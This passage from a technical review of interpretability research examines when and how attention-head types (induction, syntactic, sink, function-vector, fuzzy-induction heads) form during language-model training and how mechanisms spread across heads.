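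The circuits also looked broadly similar across model sizes, although the 160-million-parameter model didn't use duplicate-token heads and larger models did. Larger models' circuits had more components, and the set of components was more stable. Tigges and colleagues warn that the results could differ for harder tasks, which may have more possible solutions.

All these Pythia models share a dataset, a batch size and a context length. If many kinds of head form between 1 and 8 billion tokens, they may depend on each other, or each may respond separately to the same training conditions. Pythia checkpoints alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Doing so requires changing the training conditions, which researchers have done for one other kind of head.

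### Attention that follows grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its heads attend from a word to a grammatically related one, such as from a noun to its adjective, a pattern they call syntactic attention structure. They measured it by taking the best head for each grammatical relation and counting how often its strongest attention linked the right pair of words.

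In all three runs, this score rose abruptly between about 20,000 and 30,000 updates, along with a steep fall in the loss. Soon afterwards, the model improved on BLiMP, a test that asks which of two similar sentences is grammatical. To find out whether the attention pattern caused the improvement, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss during training:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}}+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma(i,j)$$

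Here $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. After 100,000 updates, the averages over three runs were:

| Training | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
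| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 updates | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the usual jump in grammatical ability. But the structure also competes with some other useful strategy, which appeared at around 6,000 updates in the suppressed models. This competition resembles the race between induction heads and memorisation. Brief suppression made the structure form sooner and more strongly, while longer suppression prevented its abrupt rise. The benefit of brief suppression was no longer significant after more training.

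But across random seeds, models with stronger syntactic attention weren't better at grammar. Syntactic attention may only need to reach a certain level before grammatical ability can develop, which would reconcile this result with the suppression experiment.

For BERT's batch and context size, the formula for when induction heads form predicts about 1,500 updates, less than a tenth of the number it took for syntactic attention to form. The same constants probably don't apply, because BERT learns from only the 15% of tokens that are hidden and its learning rate rose for the first 10,000 updates. Batch size could still shift the timing of syntactic attention in the same direction as it does for induction heads.

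Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found that syntactic attention in Pythia appeared at around 512 million tokens, before induction heads. They also trained small GPT-2-style models with various batch sizes. In a two-layer model with batches of only four sequences, syntactic attention rose between 16 and 64 million tokens, and induction heads were present by 64 million. They conclude that the timing depends on the number of updates as well as the number of tokens.

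Aoyama and colleagues later described batch size as having similar effects on syntactic attention and induction heads, which supports the view that it shifts both in the same direction. The evidence doesn't show that their timing follows the same formula, because nobody has fitted a comparable one for syntactic attention, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether its timing is also independent of model size.

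Aoyama and Wilcox also used training penalties to suppress either syntactic attention or copying. Each penalty reduced the heads it targeted and the associated ability, but they didn't test whether suppressing one kind of head delayed the other. Such a test would help show whether the two kinds form as part of a common change or respond to batch size in the same way.

The main question was how well a model's predictions match human reading times. The match usually peaked at about the time these heads formed and then declined. Removing heads one at a time from saved models did not reliably explain the decline, but suppressing syntactic attention throughout training generally reduced the decline. A head's formation may therefore affect what the model learns next, and removing the head afterwards wouldn't reveal that effect.

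### Attention sinks

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu compared induction heads with attention sinks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, at around ten checkpoints per model. Xu divided each head's attention to the relevant position by its average attention elsewhere. A head counted as an induction head at a ratio of 50, and as a sink at a ratio of 30 towards the first token.

| Model | At least three induction heads | Sinks are 10% of heads | Sinks are 50% of heads |
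|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion, the first checkpoint | 41 billion | 419 billion |

Xu concludes that attention sinks form 10 to 20 times later than induction heads in OLMo and OLMoE. But this counts induction heads as formed when three appear, and sinks as formed only when half of all heads have changed. With a 10% threshold for sinks, the gap in OLMoE is only about twofold, though it could be larger because the induction heads could have formed well before the first checkpoint. In OLMo, the gap is about elevenfold with either threshold.

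Pythia's checkpoints in this comparison jump from 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens, so they don't show whether induction heads or sinks formed first. At 2.1 billion tokens, Xu found an induction head with a ratio of 125, while *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) gives an average ratio of only 3 for the heads that later became sinks. So induction probably came first in Pythia too.

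The share of sinks also grew differently in each model. In OLMo, it rose from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion. In Pythia, it rose more gradually, from 11% at 6 billion tokens to 46% at 80 billion and 58% at 300 billion. In OLMoE, it rose from 4% at 20 billion tokens to 42% at 104 billion, then slowly to 76%. Xu describes OLMo and OLMoE as trained on the same data, and attributes the difference between them to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts architecture.

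The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because each OLMoE update also covers about twice as many tokens as OLMo's. Which model's growth looks more sudden also depends on the time scale. OLMo's curve is steeper on a logarithmic scale, but as a share of training, OLMoE's first large rise was at least as abrupt. It took less than 2% of training, while OLMo's jump happened somewhere within an interval of about 5%.

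None of the three models had sinks in its first two layers at any checkpoint. Sinks appeared first around the middle of the network and then spread. In OLMo, counting layers from 0, layer 4 had one by 10 billion tokens, but layer 2 had none until 264 billion. A theory based only on which layers can form sinks wouldn't predict this order.

Training settings also seem to affect sinks differently from induction heads. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports fewer sinks with an extreme learning rate or no weight decay, and more with longer training. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), the unusually large residual-stream values that accompany sinks kept growing when weight decay was removed near their peak, but declined when it was left on. At the usual settings, induction heads form too early for weight decay to have much effect.

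The residual stream dimensions that carry the sink vary between random seeds, but *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* finds that they settle early within each run. Adding a gate that controls the output of attention can largely prevent sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) finds that, in models with Pythia-410M's architecture, attention to the first token normally increases sharply in middle and late layers but stays much lower with the gate.

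### Heads that join and leave a circuit

Xu found an overlap of only about a third between the first and final induction heads, but the cause differed between models. In Pythia and OLMoE, some strong early heads dropped out and others joined. In OLMo, the early circuit was a single head, which remained, and two more joined later, which also gives an overlap of one third.

The changes were largest in OLMoE, where the ratios of the two strongest early heads fell from above 150 to 3 or below. But one of these heads kept contributing to copying.

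A head can also matter for induction without ever passing the prefix-matching test. One OLMoE head detected duplicates throughout training and never attended like an induction head. Removing it still lowered accuracy on Xu's copying test by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. So a list based on prefix matching can include heads that will soon leave the circuit and omit heads that the circuit depends on.

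In all three models, heads that became sinks stayed sinks, unlike induction heads. Retrieval heads, which find relevant information in a long text, may also be fairly stable. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked the 30 strongest during additional training on long texts. After the first 20 billion tokens, 24 of them were still among the strongest 30, and after that, the top 30 at neighbouring checkpoints overlapped by more than 93%. But these heads had formed before the study began, and neighbouring checkpoints naturally overlap more than the first and last ones.

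It is easier to predict which heads will perform induction when developers enlarge a model by duplicating its layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that most of the strongest induction heads in such a model are further-trained copies of early ones. Function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task a prompt demonstrates, appeared later than induction heads.

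### When attention patterns and their effects come apart

Using a head's attention pattern to tell when it formed assumes that the pattern appears when the head starts to matter. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu tested this assumption with a "closure test". Xu identified heads of one type in a finished model, removed them at earlier checkpoints, and compared the damage with that from removing five random groups of the same size.

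After 2 billion training tokens, the OLMo heads that later became sinks did not attend especially to the first token. Their first-token attention ratio was 0.6, far below the threshold of 30 for a sink. But removing them lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random heads. Pythia's future sinks also mattered for accuracy at 2 billion tokens, when their average ratio was 3. In OLMoE, the ratio rose from 30 to 187 between 419 and 838 billion tokens, but the drop in accuracy from removing the heads hardly changed.

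Xu describes this as a function that exists before its attention pattern. Another explanation is that these heads first did something else and became sinks later. The test shows that the heads were useful, but not that they were already doing the job they would later do as sinks. The standard deviations are rough because they come from only five random groups. In OLMo at 2 billion tokens, the loss showed almost no damage specific to these heads.

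The reverse happened with previous-token heads in Pythia at 1 billion tokens. They already attended strongly to the preceding token, with a ratio of 74, but removing them didn't reduce accuracy and improved the loss. This may be because the model still had hardly any induction heads to use the information they copied, as Howe's measurements of smaller Pythia models suggest. That doesn't explain why removing the heads helped, or what had strengthened their attention to the preceding token.

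Trott's finding that previous-token attention appears at a consistent time therefore doesn't establish when those heads become useful. The same is true of any timing based on attention alone. Xu is the sole author of both papers, and the order of events needs checking with more seeds and more closely spaced checkpoints.

### How far the induction account predicted each head

In the table, "existence" means the account gives a reason for that kind of head to form, and "membership" means it identifies which heads will perform the function. "Abruptness" refers to how suddenly the observed curves change. The curves don't always show whether interdependent parts caused a sudden change.

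| Head type | Existence | Timing | Abruptness | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Yes, as part of the circuit | Yes, near the time induction heads form, though possibly earlier in larger models | Yes | No, the layer varies between seeds |
| Word-meaning | No | Similar to induction in Pythia, for unknown reasons | Partly, larger models keep improving | No |
| Successor | No | Similar to induction in Pythia, for unknown reasons | Roughly | No, heads can replace each other |
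| Name-mover | No | Only that it should follow induction | Roughly | No, heads can replace each other |
| Copy-suppression | No | Only that it should follow copying | Yes in two models, but speed varies | No |
| Syntactic | No | Only the direction of the batch-size effect | Yes | No |
| Attention sink | No | No, most form much later | Mixed | No, although sinks rarely change back |

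## Heads for few-shot learning, and whether they grow out of induction heads

Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a language model should answer "Cairo". An induction head can't supply this answer, because "Cairo" doesn't appear in the prompt. The examples only show what the task is, and the model has to apply it to a new country. If induction heads play a major role in all kinds of in-context learning, as Olsson and colleagues argued, explaining how they form would also explain much of few-shot learning.

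### Separating two kinds of head

In 2024, Todd and colleagues found attention heads whose output encodes the task. They averaged the outputs of a few heads over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms. When they added the result to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model performed the task. This vector is called a function vector, and the heads that produce it are function-vector heads.

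Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts. The head's function-vector score is how much this raises the probability of the right answer $y$:

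$$S_{FV}(h)=p\big(y\mid \text{shuffled prompt},\,h\leftarrow\bar h_{\text{task}}\big)-p\big(y\mid\text{shuffled prompt}\big)$$

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on the induction score and the top 2% on the function-vector score. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing the best induction heads therefore also removes some of the function-vector mechanism. To separate the two, they removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa.

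In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it considerably. The difference grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model both kinds of head mattered about equally. This method may understate the role of induction, since it leaves in place the heads that do both jobs.

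Yin and Steinhardt also tested Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score, which compares the loss early and late in a text. In models with at least 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more for this score than function-vector heads. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

### Heads that change role

In seven Pythia models, induction scores rose sharply around update 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. Function-vector scores began to rise around update 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and kept rising gradually until the end of training. Many of the strongest function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

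They suggest that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, and that the model replaces the induction heads once it learns a better mechanism. This would explain why few-shot accuracy starts to improve when induction heads appear, but not why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

They also consider that these heads may do both jobs at once, so that the induction score falls only because their attention is divided among more tasks. They find this less convincing because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. This is good evidence that some function-vector heads work without induction, but weak evidence about the heads that changed.

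Some heads may also be well placed for both induction and few-shot learning, for instance because they are in the right layers, and learn induction first because it is easier. Induction would then come earlier without helping the later mechanism to form. Heads changed only from induction heads to function-vector heads, but that doesn't rule this out. Function-vector scores were low until update 16,000, so hardly any head could have changed in the other direction. Heads that lose the induction role also don't always take up few-shot learning. Some of the early induction heads that Xu followed in Pythia 1B ended up attending mostly to the first token.

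### Training without a reward for copying

Changing the training can show whether function-vector heads need induction heads, which measuring checkpoints can't. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text, using Pythia's settings. They trained one normally. For the other, they left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the context. This excluded 31.7% of tokens, so the model gained nothing from learning to copy them.

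After 5,000 updates, the ordinary model continued repeated random text correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so the reduced training signal didn't cause the gap. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8. Only one did in the altered model, where prefix matching developed gradually over about 1,800 updates.

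The altered model could still do few-shot learning. On 34 tasks in which a model has to produce an answer instead of extracting it from the question, its average accuracy was nearly the same as the unaltered model's. When the examples never contained the right answer, both models began to improve at about the same time. Function-vector heads still formed in the altered model, which relied on them for these tasks.

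| Task | Ordinary model | No reward for copying | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% | 29.1% |
| Present to past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% | 38.9% |
| French to English | 11.0% | 11.9% | 14.5% |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 64.6% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| Person to instrument | 23.9% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Average of all 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% |

The altered model did much worse on tasks with few possible answers, such as sentiment, where copying helps because the right answer often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples that shared the right answer, the ordinary model averaged 15.1% and the altered one 22.1%. This test favours the altered model, because an ordinary model tends to copy one of the wrong answers it has just seen.

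The stricter version also ignored tokens that completed a merely similar pair, which excluded 52.5% of the text. Its average fell by almost half. This could mean that few-shot learning depends on a looser form of copying, or only that the model lost too much useful training.

The usual jump in the in-context learning score disappeared in the altered models. Even the ordinary model showed no jump when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying couldn't predict. The jump therefore probably reflects copying, not few-shot learning.

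These results are strong evidence that few-shot learning doesn't need the usual abrupt formation of many induction heads. But one strong prefix-matching head remained, so few-shot learning may still need some induction. Most of the results come from a single training run per model, although two more seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reduces the need for induction heads in another way, by building a copying component into the model. At 1.7 billion parameters, these models formed 4 induction heads, while ordinary models formed 13 to 15. The number of induction heads a model forms therefore seems to depend on how much copying they need to do.

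### Several abrupt changes, or none

Few-shot learning might still begin with its own abrupt change. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) looked for one in a small transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer and an MLP at the end. Each sequence contained four labeled items, followed by a new item to label. Three tasks assigned different labels to the same 64 classes of item. All the examples in a sequence came from one task, but they weren't designed to include the new item, so the model couldn't rely on copying its label. It had to work out the task from the examples and recall the label for the new item.

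It formed three circuits in succession, each with its own jump in accuracy:

| Circuit | First layer | Second layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the examples | Attends to the new item | Attends to the new item | 30–40% |
| Uses only the labels | Attends to the example labels | Attends to the new item | About 75% |
| Uses the full examples | Joins each label to its item | Attends to the example labels | 100% |

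The first circuit recalls labels for the new item but can't tell which of the three tasks applies. The second can eliminate some of them. Minegishi and colleagues work this out for a simpler version with two tasks, $K$ classes and $K$ labels, where no label repeats within a sequence. The model remembers two candidate labels for the new item. If one of them appears among the examples, it belongs to another item, so the other candidate must be right. The four example labels come from the $K-1$ labels that aren't the answer, so they include the wrong candidate with probability $4/(K-1)$. Guessing in the remaining cases gives an accuracy of

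$$\frac{4}{K-1}+\frac12\left(1-\frac{4}{K-1}\right)=\frac12+\frac{2}{K-1}$$

This is 79% for 8 classes but only 56% for 32, and trained models matched it closely. With many classes, the second circuit is hardly better than the first. In the full task, models with 128 or 256 classes went straight from the first circuit to the third, so the number of abrupt changes depends on the data.

With two heads per layer, accuracy rose much more smoothly. One head specialised in remembered labels, while the other came to use the full examples. The attention patterns still changed abruptly, and at around update 30,000 the second head showed the pattern of the labels-only circuit without a corresponding change in the accuracy curve. Accuracy jumped several times in the one-head model and not at all in the two-head model, rather than once, as might be expected from induction heads. A large model's smooth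 few-shot curve is therefore weak evidence that its circuits formed gradually.

The third circuit's first layer joins each label to the item before it, much as a previous-token head does in an induction circuit. But the second layer combines information from all the examples instead of copying one label. A theory of induction heads might predict the first step, but not the second. The model only had to recognise one of three tasks it already knew, which is easier than learning a new one from a prompt.

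### Heads that work against the right answer

Some function-vector heads work against the right answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied fully trained Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using prompts that demonstrated a rule, such as answering A when two digits add up to more than 7 and B otherwise. Among the heads that responded to the examples' labels, "writers" supported the right answer and "cancellers" suppressed it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family.

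The two groups can mask each other's effects. In one case, removing the writers reduced the right answer's advantage by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. One group of cancellers supported the right answer when the task was to give antonyms, so whether a head appears to change role during training could depend on which tasks the researchers test. However, Wang chose the heads by a different criterion from the usual function-vector score, and the models were right only 55–61% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

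### Induction by meaning

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, trace a more complete circuit in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts label sentences with arbitrary words, for instance "foo" after praise and "bar" after complaints. The answer is in the prompt, but the new sentence doesn't repeat an earlier one, so the model has to find the label by meaning. In Qwen3-4B, this takes four groups of heads:

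- About 20 heads in the middle layers attend from each label to the sentence before it and record the sentence's class at the label.
- About 90 "readers" in later layers match the class of the new sentence against these records and copy the matching labels.
- Early heads detect whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the readers attend mostly to the first token and copy little. Gao and Gao call this control the gate.
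- About two dozen "brakes" lower the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

The first two steps are the induction circuit with classes in place of tokens. Gao and Gao describe the readers as induction heads that match on a class. But ordinary induction heads don't necessarily help. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the 16 heads with the highest induction scores made the right label more likely relative to the wrong one, by about a nat.

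Gao and Gao also tested the corresponding abilities at checkpoints of two OLMo-2 models:

| Ability | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | Present at the first checkpoint, 21 billion tokens | Present at the first checkpoint, 42 billion tokens |
| Holding back when no label repeats | Appears between 315 and 839 billion | Present at 42 billion |
| Choosing a label by class | Never appears | Appears by 630 billion |

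They conclude that the circuit assembles in this order, but neither model shows the whole order. The smaller one separates the first two abilities, and the larger one separates the third from the others. The tests used only 30 prompts per checkpoint, and because they measure behaviour, they don't show when the heads themselves formed. Even so, the results clearly show a long delay before the third ability and its absence from the 1B model, which could copy from early on.

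The gate seems to depend on the training data. When Gao and Gao trained a small transformer on a similar artificial task, it learned to match by class, but no gate formed when copying always gave the right answer. When they made the answer unpredictable in prompts without a repeated label, a gate formed in all four runs that learned the task.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar delay in OLMo-2 7B. The prompts define endings for made-up words, show three of four possible combinations and ask for the fourth. Copying the closest example gives a wrong answer. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the requested combination came to influence the model's answer more than the closest example did. Accuracy passed chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model began to write the right form unaided at about 3.6 trillion.

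Yang and colleagues penalised ten copying heads in a 360-million-parameter model until the heads stopped attending to the misleading ending. The model still never produced the right form, so copying was not merely hiding a skill it already had. Training a larger model on documents that define endings and then prompt for them did create the skill.

### Precondition, early stage or separate development

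| Relationship to induction heads | What it would let one predict |
|---|---|
| Precondition | Function-vector heads cannot form before induction heads, and preventing induction prevents them |
| Common early stage | Early induction heads are more likely than other heads to become function-vector heads |
| Separate development | Timing depends on the few-shot tasks and their data, so the date of induction gives little information |

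Induction heads are unlikely to be a strict precondition for function-vector heads, which formed in Şahin and colleagues' model with very little copying. Few-shot learning may still need previous-token information or a small amount of prefix matching. Even then, the timing of induction would only set the earliest point at which few-shot learning could appear. In Pythia, function-vector scores began to rise after about 16 times as much training as induction scores did, and OLMo-2 1B never learned to choose labels by class.

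Individual heads in Pythia commonly go through an early induction stage, but nobody has shown that this can be used to forecast their later roles. Yin and Steinhardt started from the finished function-vector heads and traced them back through training. A forecast would require starting from all the early induction heads and counting how many later change role.

The evidence best fits few-shot learning heads and induction heads developing largely separately, with some shared parts. Both kinds of circuit need to attach information about one piece of text to the piece that follows, so an explanation of how induction heads form may predict that step. But few-shot learning also depends on representing a task or the class of a sentence, and the explanation doesn't predict when a model will learn to do that.

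## Mechanisms spread over several heads or stored in superposition

Prefix-matching and function-vector scores are computed for individual heads, and a formation curve plots a head's score across training checkpoints. This approach assumes that each head has one main job and that no other head shares it. The assumption fails under attention superposition, where each computation uses several heads and each head takes part in several computations. Tracking every head in a model through training could then fail to show when any of its mechanisms formed.

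### Three mechanisms in two heads

Suppose two heads, A and B, have to detect three kinds of target: the token that an induction head would attend to (the induction target), the end of the last sentence, and an unclosed bracket. Each head writes a single number, equal to its attention to whichever target is present. The rest of its attention goes to the first token and contributes nothing. The next layer combines the two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and sets negative results to zero:

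| Target present | $a$ | $b$ | Induction signal, $a-b$ | Sentence signal, $b-a$ | Bracket signal, $a+b-0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction target | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence end | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bracket | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The two heads detect all three targets without error if only one is present at a time. If an induction target and a sentence end are both present and their attention contributions add, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.8. The first two signals then disappear, and the model wrongly detects a bracket. The arrangement is therefore useful only if the targets rarely coincide.

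Suppose head A has a prefix-matching score of 0.6 and head B has one of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, only A counts as an induction head. But A attends just as strongly to brackets, and the induction signal depends on B attending less than A to the induction target. At an earlier checkpoint, both heads might give the induction target 0.6 of their attention. A's score would already have its final value, but the induction signal would be zero. The mechanism would form later, when B's score fell.

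Ablating B would also be misleading. Removing it raises the induction signal from 0.4 to 0.6, but the signal then also appears at 0.6 whenever there is a bracket. A test on repeated random tokens with no brackets would show only the increase, so B would seem to work against induction.

Trained heads can share tasks in a similar way. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes attention models that learn several regression tasks at once. When a model had four heads for two tasks, each task got its own pair of heads, but when it had three, all three contributed to both tasks.

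An older toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) fit five attention patterns into two heads. Each pattern had its own random rule for what to copy, and the model learned how to mix the patterns and their copying rules. The five ended up in a regular geometric arrangement, much like features that share too few dimensions. This happened when the copying rules were sparse (most of their entries were zero), but usually not when they were dense. However, the researchers supplied the attention patterns, so the model never had to learn where to attend, and learning this is a large part of why induction heads are slow to form.

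### Signs of spreading in language models

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for the same thing in a real model in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a substitute for an attention layer of an 18-layer transformer that splits the layer's work into 100,000 features. Each feature moves one piece of information between positions, using its own weighted mix of the layer's attention patterns. They also trained a restricted version in which every feature had to use a single head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

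They describe this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. The restriction could have caused some of the gap by making the substitute harder to train. The features that performed induction relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads, so induction seems less affected by superposition than other mechanisms.

Features may also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues studied layers 4 and 10, which they chose because these contained the clearest induction heads. They trained one dictionary of features on what the heads in both layers read from the tokens they attend to. This joint dictionary needed about half as many active features as using a separate dictionary for each layer. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) uses a different decomposition method and finds that about 25% of the learned attention units are spread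 across several heads.

Even previous-token attention, the best-understood part of the induction circuit, can involve several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces, each of which can span all the heads in a layer. One query piece and one key piece, both active on more than 96% of tokens, produced most of the attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention in every head that showed it, while removing other query pieces had no visible effect.

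The strongest previous-token head gave the previous token only about 60% of its attention. It also attended to earlier punctuation and line breaks, using the same query piece with a different key piece. Weak evidence suggests that the heads read and write mostly different parts of the residual stream, which would let them together carry forward more information than one head could. If so, a curve for the strongest head would track only part of what later heads can use.

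Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish spreading a mechanism over several heads from superposition, which also requires more computations than heads. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, suspect that attention superposition occurs in large language models but know of no confirmed example. They would want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several are viewed together. Previous-token attention doesn't qualify, because it is visible in individual heads. There is therefore stronger evidence that mechanisms use several heads than that they do so because there are too few heads for each computation to have its own.

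### Induction on features in a production model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, traced how. They write a head's attention score, before the softmax, as a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score}\approx\sum_{f,g} x_f\,y_g\;\mathbf d_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,\mathbf d_g$$

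Here $x_f$ is the strength of feature $f$ at the current position, $y_g$ is the strength of feature $g$ at the earlier position, and $\mathbf d$ is a feature's direction in the residual stream. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend where it did.

Both steps of the small-model circuit were present. One set of heads copied "Aunt" forward to "Sally", and another attended from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally" and copied the name. But neither set matched on tokens alone. The first responded mainly to a first name that followed a title, although the analysis left out the effect of position. The second combined a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", the match between "Mary" and the token after "Mary" added to a separate match on aunts' names.

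Kamath and colleagues then weakened the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only in the chosen heads' attention computation. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. To get this effect, they had to intervene in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of all the others, which suggests that heads in later layers normally compensate.

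Some heads in Haiku perform fuzzy induction, which matches features instead of tokens and so doesn't need a repeated token. In a poem, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Luger and colleagues found that a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads match words across languages, words with their opposites, the first items of different lists, or "aunt" with "uncle".

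Scherlis had already noticed some fuzzy matching of similar tokens in what induction heads copied in two-layer models. The poetry head is fuzzy only in where it attends.

Literal induction heads are common in Haiku's early layers, while those in its middle layers are fuzzier and can match related tokens as well as exact repeats. Luger and colleagues' induction score measures attention on literal repeats in ordinary text, so it doesn't track fuzzy matching. The usual prefix-matching score doesn't either, because it uses random tokens, which lack relationships such as rhymes and opposites. Plotting that score over training could correctly show when literal copying develops in a large model but miss most of the induction that develops later. Each kind of match would need its own score, and there could be many kinds. Jermyn and colleagues found induction on surnames, on syllables starting with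 C or K, and on words for directions, though their method didn't reproduce the model's attention patterns accurately.

### Heads with several jobs and heads with one broad job

A head can also do more than its score suggests. In GPT-2 Small, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds that one head matters for two unrelated tasks, copying digits and completing web addresses. It also compares two induction heads in layer 5 that look redundant. One specialises in matches of at least two tokens, while the other mostly needs only one.

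Luger and colleagues examined an early head in Haiku that earlier work had linked to line width. The head attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model work out how long the lines are. It also attends between the parts of a year, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776, and between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret". Its queries, keys and outputs fall into separate clusters for the three behaviours. Unexpectedly, the head attends strongly between the parts of a year only for years from 1000 to 1986.

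Researchers call a component polysemantic if it performs several unrelated tasks. For a neuron in an MLP, this implies superposition. The neuron writes along a single direction, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish its tasks. An attention head writes to many dimensions. If it uses different dimensions for different tasks, later layers can distinguish them without the outputs of other heads. Luger and colleagues don't know whether the line-width head does this.

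Three curves could then describe the head's formation, one for each job. This is easier than dealing with superposition because a researcher can test each job on separate text, but the researcher must know about all three.

Kamath and colleagues had also studied how Haiku answers multiple-choice questions. Certain heads attend to the option that carries a "correct answer" feature and copy its letter. Moving this feature to another option changed Haiku's answer. When Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads on ordinary text, none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head also worked in sentiment classification and dialogue between two speakers. In each case it attended to content the model had marked as relevant and copied it.

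The head seems to have one general behaviour rather than several. The marks for relevant content in different settings point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. A single behaviour is Luger and colleagues' best guess, but they have checked only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test. A sudden rise in multiple-choice accuracy during training could come from this head forming, or from the model starting to mark correct answers for a head that already existed. The head's attention to the right option would rise in both cases.

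Another head attends to items that don't belong. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, the head attended from the country's name most strongly to the one foreign city. The same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a text about Zambia, because an earlier head had copied Zambian features to that position. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", this attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head depends on an earlier head's output, just as an induction head depends on a previous-token head, but nobody could guess this from the tokens it connects.

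### Large weights that do nothing useful

Following weights instead of attention patterns has the same problem. When many connections share a few dimensions, strengthening one changes others as a side effect. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looked for these interference weights, defined as connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

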